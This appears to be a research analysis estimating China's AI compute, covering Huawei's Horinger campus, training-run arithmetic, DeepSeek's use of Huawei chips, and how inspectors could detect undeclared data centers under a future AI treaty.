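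Older Chinese totals don't help. A white paper translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives China's total compute in 2020 as 135 EFLOPS, with more than 40% of it, or at least 54 EFLOPS, for AI. If the 90 EFLOPS for 2024 came from the same measure, China's AI compute would have grown by only about two thirds during four years of rapid building, so the two figures must measure different things.

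### Shares of the world's compute

In early April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute. ChinaTalk's total is 14% of the same worldwide stock of 20 million H100e, though ChinaTalk rounds it to an eighth. Both can be right because they measure different quantities:

| Estimate | Quantity | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's ownership data at launch | Owned, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% |
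| The same with Epoch AI's smuggling median | Owned | 8–9% |
| Epoch AI's import explorer | Located | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk's total | Usable | 14% |

Epoch AI added smuggled Nvidia chips to its ownership data on April 30 (*Changelog*, 2026), so the 5% figure from launch is out of date. Anyone who quotes it now should say that it excludes those chips.

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk give similar totals for the chips China acquired legally or made itself, but the estimates aren't independent because ChinaTalk took most of its figures from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's smuggling report puts nearly 300,000 H100e at about a quarter of that total, which implies roughly 1.2 million. ChinaTalk's figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei add up to 1.16 million. Epoch AI counts every Huawei Ascend chip as sold to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales abroad.

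Shares also change quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the world stock at the end of 2025. China's share of the world total would therefore fall even if its own total grew by half that year.

### Overlaps, dead chips and idle chips

The parts of the sum can overlap. If a Chinese company bought H20s for a data center it leases in Malaysia, those chips could be counted under both legal imports and remote access. Epoch AI thinks most chips that Chinese companies own are in China, so this overlap is probably small. Megaspeed could cause a larger overlap, because counting all its missing chips as both smuggled and rented would raise the usable total by about 4%.

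Comparisons between countries can also count rented chips twice, for example by adding the share China can use to the share America owns. Some of the rented capacity isn't exclusively Chinese either, since a cloud company could rent it to an American customer once the Chinese customer's contract ends.

ChinaTalk acknowledges that it didn't subtract chips that have burnt out. The deduction is probably modest because most of the compute is recent. As an illustration, if 5% of chips failed each year and the average chip was a year and a half old, about 7% would no longer work, or 130,000 of the H100e inside China. Even if every A100 bought before the 2022 controls had stopped working, the usable total would fall by only 2%. Smuggled chips may fail permanently more often, since Nvidia won't service them.

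Idle chips belong in a total of usable compute because their owners can still use them, even though they train no models and serve no users. China probably has many. Tao describes a government strategy of building moderately ahead of demand. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, still singles out AI data centers built by local governments and state-backed investors as needing improvement.

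The most common Chinese utilization figure measures how many racks are occupied, not how many chips are busy. H3C's *双轮驱动人工智能产业加速发展*, a presentation by a Chinese equipment maker, puts occupancy at the country's national computing hubs at about 63%. The Beijing Municipal Government's glossary defines this kind of rate as racks in use divided by total racks, so a rack full of idle servers can count as occupied. Multiplying ChinaTalk's total by 63% would be a mistake, because empty racks contain no chips and were never part of its chip counts. The rate is useful when an analyst starts from a building's power capacity, as Epoch AI did at Horinger.

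MIIT's five-year plan calls for better monitoring and matching of supply with demand to raise utilization. Chinese AI centers used an estimated third of their chip-hours in early 2024. If they used half, they would do 50% more computing with the same chips.

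## From capacity to a training run

Even an exact count of the chips at a site doesn't show that a developer can train a frontier model there. The chips have to be installed and running, able to work together on one job, available to a single developer, assigned to training, and reliable enough to finish the run. Satellite images and permits mostly help establish whether the chips are installed.

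### The conditions at Horinger

There is fairly good evidence that hardware has been installed at Huawei's Horinger campus. Fans were turning at three buildings by August 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate of 81,000 H100e already allows for empty racks.

These chips may not all be able to work on one job. Epoch AI treats buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data center and notes that they may not share a network. One of Horinger's running buildings is in the West Zone and the other two are in the South Zone. If no fast network joins the zones, the largest possible run would use the two southern buildings, with about 62,000 H100e. Using all of Horinger's roughly 113,000 chips in one run would also be unusual. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, reported training a model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips.

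Cottier and Bye think Horinger likely serves a varied set of users and applications. At American sites too, the owner may not be the user. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 in Memphis, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. Epoch AI lists no user for DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, which had an estimated 280,000 H100e in January 2026, three and a half times Horinger's compute.

The servers at Horinger suit both training and inference, so the equipment doesn't show which of the two they do.

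### Ninety days of computing

If an analyst grants all these conditions, the size of the run follows from a short formula:

training compute = peak operations per second × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into the model's own calculations. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) writes that Huawei reported about 30% utilization for a tuned run on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. He assumes that failures, restarts and delays take up 25–60% of the elapsed time. Losing half the time would cut the effective rate to 15%.

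Epoch AI rates Horinger at 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds:

1.6 × 10²⁰ × 30% × 7.8 million ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations

1.6 × 10²⁰ × 15% × 7.8 million ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations

Both results are too high for Horinger's present chips, which would have to train with 16-bit numbers at half the speed. Halving the results gives 0.9–1.9 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's uncertainty about the number of chips widens the range to roughly 0.4–3.3 × 10²⁶.

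Epoch AI estimates the training compute of published models either from the hardware, as here, or by counting operations. A common approximation for the count is:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion of them but uses only about 48 billion for each token. Training it on 35 trillion tokens took about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. It would have taken 33 times as many operations if every parameter had been active for every token.

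Estimates for the newest American models are guesses. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated, based on Anthropic's overall compute supply, that the company used around 10²⁷ operations to train its Mythos model. The table compares Horinger with that guess, Cunningham's estimates for two Chinese models, and estimates from Epoch AI and its mid-2025 list.

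| Training run | Operations | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos (Anthropic) | about 10 × 10²⁶ | Speculation |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's largest known run |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| **Horinger, 90 days, 16-bit** | **0.9–1.9 × 10²⁶** | **Every chip on one run** |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 0.24 × 10²⁶ | Assumes 35 trillion tokens |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0.21 × 10²⁶ | From hardware and duration |
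| LongCat 2.0 (Meituan) | 0.10 × 10²⁶ | From disclosed size and data |

Horinger could complete a run the size of Kimi K3's in two or three weeks, but one the size of Grok 4's would take 8 to 16 months. Running for longer helps only up to a point, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A nine-month run at Horinger would do three times as much computing as a 90-day one, but in the extra six months the largest runs elsewhere would grow by a factor of about 2.2 if they kept to Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year.

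### Compute that never reaches the final run

As far as outsiders know, every developer uses only part of its compute for a final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). Most of the R&D share goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the developer never releases.

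In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of that spending that went to final runs at three companies. They took the R&D compute spending of MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, from the companies' stock market listing documents. They estimated the cost of training each company's released models from training compute, utilization and the hourly price of a chip. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. Without the training cost of one video model, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

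Suppose a developer owned only the chips at Horinger, and used half its compute for R&D and 10–23% of that half for final runs. Its final runs in a year would together use the equivalent of 18 to 41 days of the whole site. At 30% utilization, that is 0.4–0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, shared among every model it released. The R&D and final-run percentages measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher.

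Reinforcement learning makes the calculation less certain. In this stage the model generates many possible answers, a scoring system rates them, and training reinforces the better ones. Generating answers takes most of the time and uses only a small share of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Denain and Wu put utilization for this stage at 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. If half of Horinger's 90 days went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and the rest to ordinary training at 30%, the total would be a third lower than if all 90 days ran at 30%.

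More capacity doesn't always lead to a larger training run. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though Epoch projected that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI was getting better returns from post-training, the stages that refine a model after its initial training on large amounts of text (pre-training). Similarly, the developer with the largest run may not have the most capacity. SpaceXAI probably had the least compute of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025, about 615,000 H100e compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million, but its Grok 4 is the largest known run.

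### Can more chips make up for weaker ones?

Jensen Huang has argued that China already has enough compute to build frontier AI. He said on a podcast that AI is a parallel computing problem and that China's energy is cheap, so "why can't they just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together".

Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system gives him some support. According to SemiAnalysis, each chip has a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, but the system has five times as many chips as Nvidia's 72-chip rack. It therefore delivers 300 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, almost twice as many as the rack.

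ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries that each have computing power equivalent to 2 million H100 chips. Nvidiana has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest in a few tightly connected data centers. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million, most of them older or designed for inference. ChinaTalk concludes that only Nvidiana can train the next generation of models, because of differences in numerical precision, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth.

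Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers at about twice their 8-bit speed, but measuring capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e) doesn't account for this. It also overstates the value of Huawei's 910C for training.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip's memory can feed its processor, and it matters most for inference. The 910C's memory is much slower than a B200's, as ChinaTalk points out, but the 910C also has much less arithmetic to feed. Dividing the specifications in Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by each chip's H100e gives a different picture:

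| Chip | Memory bandwidth per H100e | Chip-to-chip bandwidth per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3.3 TB/s | 0.90 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 3.2 TB/s | 0.71 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 4.2 TB/s | 0.71 TB/s |

For the same computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), Huawei's chips have more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's B200s and about the same rated connection speed. ChinaTalk's example is also an odd choice for this argument, because Huaweiopolis relies on chips like the H20, which has unusually high memory bandwidth for its computing power.

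The network argument is stronger. When developers split the training data among more chips, each chip does less arithmetic, but the amount of data it must exchange to keep its copy of the model up to date barely shrinks. Communication takes up a growing share of the time, and eventually adding chips stops helping. Failures also become more frequent as chips are added, and one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 25,000 would have a failure about every 105 minutes, and one of 100,000 about every 26 minutes.

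Huawei's software adds to these problems. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe it as unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei has sent engineers to large customers to help move their training code.

Cunningham tries to combine these factors into a ratio for each workload, estimating that an Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascends in inference but eight to ten in frontier training. At the training ratio, Horinger's 105,000 910Cs would have the training capacity of 10,500 to 13,000 GB300s, or about 26,000 to 33,000 H100e, which is well under half the site's rating. His ratios come from an engineering model with assumed utilization and downtime, so better measurements could change the training figure considerably.

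Still, ChinaTalk goes too far in ruling out training on large numbers of weak chips. Meituan said it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 domestic chips, each with less memory than an H800. Cunningham infers that they were Ascend 910Bs or similar chips. Meituan grouped them into pods of up to 48 machines and divided the work in six different ways. It says the run finished without returning to an earlier saved state. Outsiders can't verify that, and Meituan didn't disclose the run's duration, utilization or failure rate. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days and finds Meituan's account technically feasible.

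A larger weakness in Huang's argument is that China doesn't have ten times as many chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) finds that Huawei trails Nvidia in both performance per chip and number of chips, leaving it with about 1/25 of Nvidia's total compute. Cheap electricity also can't make up for a shortage of memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. It expects that gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028, while Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from almost 3 times to 9 times.

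American lawmakers have had to choose between the two measures. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed in December 2025 to cap China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. His later SCALE Act would instead limit exported chips to 110% of the performance of the best chips China can make at scale, according to ChinaTalk.

### DeepSeek's planned data center at Ulanqab

DeepSeek's reported plans in Inner Mongolia show how inferences from a site's size could be badly wrong. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays Bloomberg's description of a site of roughly one gigawatt at Ulanqab, separate from VNET's campus there. The DeepSeek site could be partly running by late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the project.

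Horinger's ratio of compute to power implies 480,000 H100e for a gigawatt site. Running for 90 days at 30% utilization, the site would perform 2.2 × 10²⁷ operations using 8-bit numbers, more than twice the guess for Mythos.

The reported order of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would fill only part of the site, and the same calculation gives 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations for those chips. TechNode reported that DeepSeek intends to use them for inference, so they might contribute nothing to a training run.

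DeepSeek could change its mind, since the chips can both train models and answer users. Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between the two uses, because chips bought to answer users can generate practice answers for the next model when demand is low. The figure of 3.7 × 10²⁶ is still a useful ceiling for the reported order, but a poor forecast of how DeepSeek will use the chips.

### Which stages of V4 used Huawei chips

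DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on April 24, 2026 and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend platform. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. As Cunningham points out, "training" could mean pre-training or any of the later stages that use less compute, and Huawei didn't specify which in its statement.

According to a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. Cunningham estimates that a fleet of that size could realistically process 3.1–4.8 trillion tokens a day with the large version of V4, or 11–17 trillion if it mostly ran the small one. He puts demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at 3–10 trillion tokens a day. Serving them could therefore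 occupy much of the fleet, leaving some capacity for post-training.

The arithmetic alone doesn't rule out pre-training. If all 16,000 were 950-series chips worth half an H100 each, 90 days at 30% utilization would provide 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times what LongCat needed. Timing is better evidence against pre-training, because Huawei's 950DT wasn't due until late 2026, months after the preview came out.

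DeepSeek's record with Huawei chips also makes pre-training on them less likely. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run for an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It also describes a Huawei-led team that has since post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on 910Cs, updating every parameter. This shows that the chips can post-train very large models, but it isn't evidence of how DeepSeek made V4.

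Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found no disclosure of Ascend training in DeepSeek's technical documents. This is inconclusive, because it also found no sign of the training hardware for at least 40% of top models. The best reading for now is that Huawei chips handle V4's inference and probably some post-training. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

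### Training across several sites

A limit on the size of a training run based on one site doesn't hold if a developer can train across several. Horinger and VNET's Ulanqab campus together have about 204,000 H100 equivalents, apparently nearly all from 910C chips. A 90-day training run using both sites, with 16-bit numbers and 30% utilization, would take 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations, almost as many as were used to train Grok 4.

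When a training run is split between distant sites, the volume of data they exchange is a bigger obstacle than the distance itself. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre. But suppose two sites train a 1.6-trillion-parameter model and exchange two bytes per parameter after each step. Each exchange is 3.2 terabytes, which takes 26 seconds over a one-terabit-per-second link. If each step takes 30 seconds and the chips have to wait for the transfer, the run loses nearly half its speed. Exchanging updates only once every 100 steps would cut the loss to about 1%, but the two copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, which can make the training less effective.

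China has built a network that might let distant data centers train one model together. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes the Future Network Test Facility, which opened on December 3, 2025 and links 40 cities. It reportedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl is an infrastructure vendor repeating the project's claim, and efficiency depends on the job. Running separate small tasks in 40 cities is far easier than keeping one large model synchronized. A named frontier model trained across the network would be much stronger evidence.

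Chips from different makers are also hard to combine in one training run. Chinese platforms can send separate jobs to different kinds of chip, but Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several vendors' hardware. The chips that generate answers for reinforcement learning are easier to spread across sites, because each group can run its own copy of the model. As developers shift compute into that stage, the size of the largest single site becomes a weaker guide to the size of the largest run.

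### From compute to capability

Even with a perfect estimate of a run's compute, an analyst wouldn't know how good the model is. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Kimi K3 is a more extreme case. Cunningham notes that Western commentators call it frontier-class, but he estimates that it used about a twentieth of Grok 4's compute. That ratio could be well off because Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much data it used, though only a very large error would close the gap.

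Better methods also lower the compute needed for a given result, by a factor of three each year according to Epoch AI's estimate, with a 90% interval of two to six. At that rate, the compute needed fell by nearly a factor of five in the 17 months from Grok 4's release to December 2026, so a developer who knew the latest methods might now match Grok 4 with a run of about 1 × 10²⁶ operations. Horinger could complete that run in 90 days. An analyst who compared the site only with the size of Grok 4's run would miss this possibility.

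Distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one, is another shortcut. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Denain and Wu reasoned that developers who can copy what works should need fewer experiments and so devote a larger share of R&D compute to final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this idea, but Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't. They rightly draw no firm conclusion, since they have only three companies to compare and the margins of error are wide. Nobody has shown how much compute distillation saved any of these developers.

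Working backward from a model's test scores to its compute also gives only a rough estimate. When Epoch AI tried it on language models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

### The largest run, its earliest date and the trend

Outside evidence is much better at showing what a site could not have done. Epoch AI's dated history of Horinger gives a ceiling on everything the site could have computed between June 11, 2025, when its first building was running, and December 5, 2026:

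19,000 × 335 days + 41,000 × 98 days + 81,000 × 109 days ≈ 19 million H100e-days

With 16-bit numbers and 30% utilization, that is about 4.9 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the amount used to train Grok 4. No run at Horinger alone could have been larger, however Huawei divided the chips among users and tasks, unless the site holds more chips than Epoch AI thinks or runs them more efficiently than assumed here. A run that also used chips at other sites could be larger.

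Construction dates give the earliest time a run could finish. If Horinger's third building started operating on August 18, 2026, a 90-day run on all three buildings could not have ended before November 16, and post-training and testing would come after that. Epoch AI notes that a developer can start with fewer chips and add more during the run. Such a run could finish earlier but would use less compute. On the reported schedule, DeepSeek's site at Ulanqab could not complete a 90-day run before early 2028.

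Trends are more reliable than single estimates, because an error that affects every date by the same factor cancels out of the growth rate. Epoch AI finds that the compute of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. Training runs have also become 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying the two rates implies that training compute grows 4.6 times a year, close to the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates separately.

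Horinger's compute quadrupled between June 2025 and August 2026, about as fast as the record grew, but it probably won't keep up. Its projected total for early 2028 is less than 4% of the 3.7 million H100e that Epoch AI expects at Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana by then.

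## Sites and chips that observers miss

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus and VNET's Ulanqab campus together hold about 204,000 H100e. China's official total for September 2026 comes to about 2.62 million H100e, so the two sites make up roughly 8% of it. Huawei may also have a site at Wuhu as large as Horinger, which would bring the share to 11%. Public researchers have not described the rest of China's compute in comparable detail, and they do not know where much of it is.

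An estimate can miss compute because nobody looked for it, because the records are private, as with most rental contracts, or because someone is hiding it, as the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly did with dummy servers. More research can find compute that nobody had looked for, but private records usually stay closed without a law, a treaty or a leak. People who are hiding chips will also adapt to new search methods, so a method that worked last year may stop working.

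Outsiders often can't tell which reason applies. C4ADS found institutions buying restricted chips in large mixed orders, and they may have done so to hide the chips or just to save paperwork. But deliberate hiding could affect a lot of hardware. If smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's interval, most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 was smuggled, and the owners of those smuggled chips would have good reason to avoid American attention.

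### How Epoch AI estimates its coverage

Epoch AI works out how much of the world's AI compute its data center database covers with a simple division:

coverage = compute at the sites in the database ÷ compute deployed worldwide

Epoch AI calculates its database's share of the world's AI computing power by adding up its estimates for individual data centers and dividing by a world total, which it bases on separate estimates of how many AI chips manufacturers have sold. When the database launched in November 2025, it listed 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide, and Epoch AI gave the share as about 15%. By August 4, 2026, the database covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia, and it has since reached 99. Epoch AI estimated its coverage on December 3 at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

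That interval allows for very different amounts of missing compute. The 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. If they average 1,000 H100e per megawatt, which is between the rates at New Carlisle and Abilene, they hold about 16 million H100e. The world total would then be 35 million at 46% coverage, 53 million at 30% and 20 million at 79%. The last figure looks too low, because the world already had about 20 million at the end of 2025 and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million in 2026. Coverage near 79% is plausible only if the listed sites hold much more than 16 million.

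Epoch AI deliberately leaves some compute out of its database by mostly limiting it to data centers that opened in 2024 or later and giving priority to the largest. It warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. The database also lacks sites that nobody has written about.

### Why a short list of Chinese sites proves little

Epoch AI's database is mostly American, so anyone who treated it as a fair sample of the world would badly underestimate China's share of computing power. Horinger, Ulanqab and a third site of Horinger's size would together have less than 2% of the 16 million H100e at the listed sites, but Epoch AI's import explorer estimates that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 went to China.

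The number of sites in a database depends on how many exist and on the chance of finding each one. Suppose two countries each have 40 large AI data centers. If researchers find 80% in one country and 10% in the other, they will list 32 and 4. Epoch AI has a better chance of finding American sites because public records are more complete in the United States. It partly compensates by including smaller sites abroad than it does in the United States.

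Counts of data centers in China suggest that many more sites exist. Hanso cites official 2023 figures of 60 "intelligent computing centers", the Chinese term for AI data centers, and 633 large data centers of all kinds. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the business intelligence firm Strider, describes a national network of more than 250 AI data centers, some still under construction. If the official compute total were spread evenly over 250 sites, each would have about 10,500 H100e. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, each site would need 22 megawatts, and Epoch AI expects to miss many sites below 100 megawatts. A database of giant data centers would therefore list few sites in a country that kept its chips in hundreds of medium-sized buildings, even if nobody was hiding them.

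An earlier database had more even coverage. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* started from public reports and used automated searches, company announcements and existing lists to find about 500 computer systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system needed, when it opened, at least 1% of the leading system's performance.

| | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Epoch AI's data center database |
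|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2025 | December 2026 |
| What it lists | Reported computer systems | Data center sites |
| Share of world compute | 10–20% | 46% |
| Share of Chinese compute | 10–20% | Roughly 10%, from the three largest known sites |

The newer database covers a much larger share of the world's compute, but it doesn't seem to cover more of China's. Its Chinese figure is a rough minimum because it leaves out any smaller Chinese entries.

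*Trends in AI Supercomputers* checked its database's coverage in four ways, and the results depended heavily on what it counted. By chip type, the database included 20–37% of the Nvidia H100s produced but less than 4% of Google's own chips. By company, it included 43% of Meta's chips, 3% of ByteDance's and none of Tencent's. It covered about half of the 25 largest known training runs. Its total for China in 2024 was 20% of an estimate by the market research firm IDC, yet it contained almost none of the chips that Nvidia had designed for China. Chinese announcements often give a system's total speed without naming its chips, so a system could count towards the national total but not towards any chip's total.

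### Sources that have closed

The clearest loss of a public source is the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers based on voluntary submissions. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), China stopped submitting systems in 2022. By then, publicity carried a risk of sanctions. After Chinese supercomputer announcements in 2019 and 2021, the United States sanctioned the manufacturer Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centers.

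The loss of the rankings reduced the database's coverage only temporarily. Fewer Chinese systems entered the database in 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024. The database covered 14% of China's computing power in 2020, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Companies were building most of the new AI systems by then, and reports from other sources replaced the missing rankings.

Individual sites are also hard to identify in official Chinese data, because some announcements give one total for a computing zone with several campuses. It is less clear that official data have worsened over time, since MIIT was still publishing its national total in September 2026. That total doesn't show where the chips are.

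Commercial satellite images could also become harder to get, because governments license the companies that sell them and can restrict sales. In August 2026, Epoch AI still had images of Horinger sharp enough to show turning fans. Losing such images would hinder estimates most in China, where analysts have few permits to use instead.

### Looking for undeclared data centers

Researchers who study possible AI treaties ask whether inspectors could find a data center that a government had promised to declare but didn't. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the main methods in *How to Catch a GPU* and conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as sites get smaller. Inspectors can more easily track new chips, because a few companies make nearly all of them, or monitor a building they already know about.

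Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliably detecting data centers in satellite images at about 10 megawatts. They base this on a building classification program by Joshua Clymer. The program recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Large cooling equipment seems to explain the difference, since smaller sites can use the same equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

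The 100% success rate is limited evidence because it comes from one study, in which none of the operators was trying to hide. It also doesn't account for false alarms, which matter when searching a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of 50,000 industrial buildings, analysts would have to check 500 buildings that aren't data centers. The program also can't recognise a data center unless someone has bought an image of the site and fed it in.

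Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 megawatts as about 10,000 H100e, but the conversion depends on the chips. Ten megawatts supports only about 4,800 H100e at Horinger's ratio and about 12,000 at Colossus 2's. A site with Huawei's chips would therefore be easier to see than one with the same compute from Nvidia's newest chips, because it would need more power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing per watt rose 34% a year in the leading systems. If that continues, the compute that fits below the 10-megawatt limit will grow at the same rate.

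Energy records can show a large, steady load, but many facilities other than AI data centers have one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves out many in China. Smelters and chip factories also run day and night, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, so this method is much more useful to inspectors under a treaty than to an outsider studying China today.

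Supply-chain accounting starts from the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten take Epoch AI's world total of 20.2 million, apparently in H100 equivalents, and find that 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

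That limit is much too high for a single cluster, because a million unaccounted chips would probably belong to many owners. But it also leaves out chips whose owner is known. The owner can put those in an unknown building, and a government could direct it to do so. Chinese production is also uncertain. Bernstein's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output differs from You and colleagues' by about 140,000 H100e. Epoch AI thinks the whole Horinger campus holds less than that, so these estimates can't rule out a second campus of that size.

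### Three signals that may fail together

Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that imagery, energy records and supply-chain accounting each have a 50% chance of revealing a particular site. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

50% × 50% × 50% = 12.5%

The chance that at least one finds it is therefore 87.5%. The 50% is invented, since nobody has measured these rates for AI data centers.

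Epoch AI usually needs a written lead before it buys satellite images or looks for permits, so both methods can miss a site that has no such lead.

Suppose a shared cause defeats all three methods in 30% of cases. For each method to keep its overall 50% chance, it must succeed in 50 ÷ 70, or about 71%, of the other cases. The chance that at least one method finds the site is then:

70% × (1 − 0.29³) ≈ 68%

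| Chance that a shared cause defeats all three | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 30% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |

In the last case, the three methods always succeed or fail together, so they are no better than one.

Repeated searches have the same weakness. If each year's search had an independent 30% chance of finding a site, five years of searching would find it 83% of the time. But if analysts miss a site because they never search its province, five years of searching elsewhere won't find it.

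*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups methods that rely on similar assumptions and proposes using several of these groups together, so that one bad assumption doesn't defeat the whole system. Adding a second satellite company to a search would give much less protection than adding a whistleblower programme, because both companies' cameras would miss a site with no visible signs.

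### Could a large site stay secret for years?

Very large sites are likely the hardest to keep secret for long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the power infrastructure of a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips is easy to see in satellite images. Public images already show the transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants with similar power needs. The draft also argues that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

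People are another risk to secrecy. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, which considers whether an AI company could hide very rapid progress, lists leaks and foreign spies among the usual reasons to doubt it, and notes that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* makes a similar argument about training spread over many places, calling it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep it secret. MIRI wants governments to adopt an agreement that depends on such detection, which is a reason to treat its confidence with some caution.

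Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident. They think nobody could fully rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e if a government actively concealed it, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that there is little public research on active concealment and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than published ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much compute China could divert before a future agreement with the United States. A comment on its post *Additional research for Plan A* gives the result as an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. Applied to the world stock at the end of 2025, that would be 20,000 to 280,000 H100e. The estimate assumes that a competent Chinese effort begins a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the group's proposed policies well. According to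 the post, team members had different intuitions and substantial uncertainty remains.

This estimate is an amount of compute, not a probability of detection. It counts a diversion as successful if the United States lacks "unambiguous evidence", so American officials might still strongly suspect one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that inspectors respond to unclear signs in steps, first asking for an explanation and then investigating, with temporary shutdowns as a later option. Such a system could make a site hard to use long before anyone proved what it was.

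The two views conflict less once the site's size is specified. A secret copy of Colossus 2, with more than a gigawatt of power, would probably not stay hidden from intelligence agencies for years. A secret copy of Horinger is within the size range that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out. It would add only about 3% to China's official total, so a national estimate could be nearly right without it. But the site could complete a training run several times the size of GPT-4's in 90 days if all its chips worked on one job.

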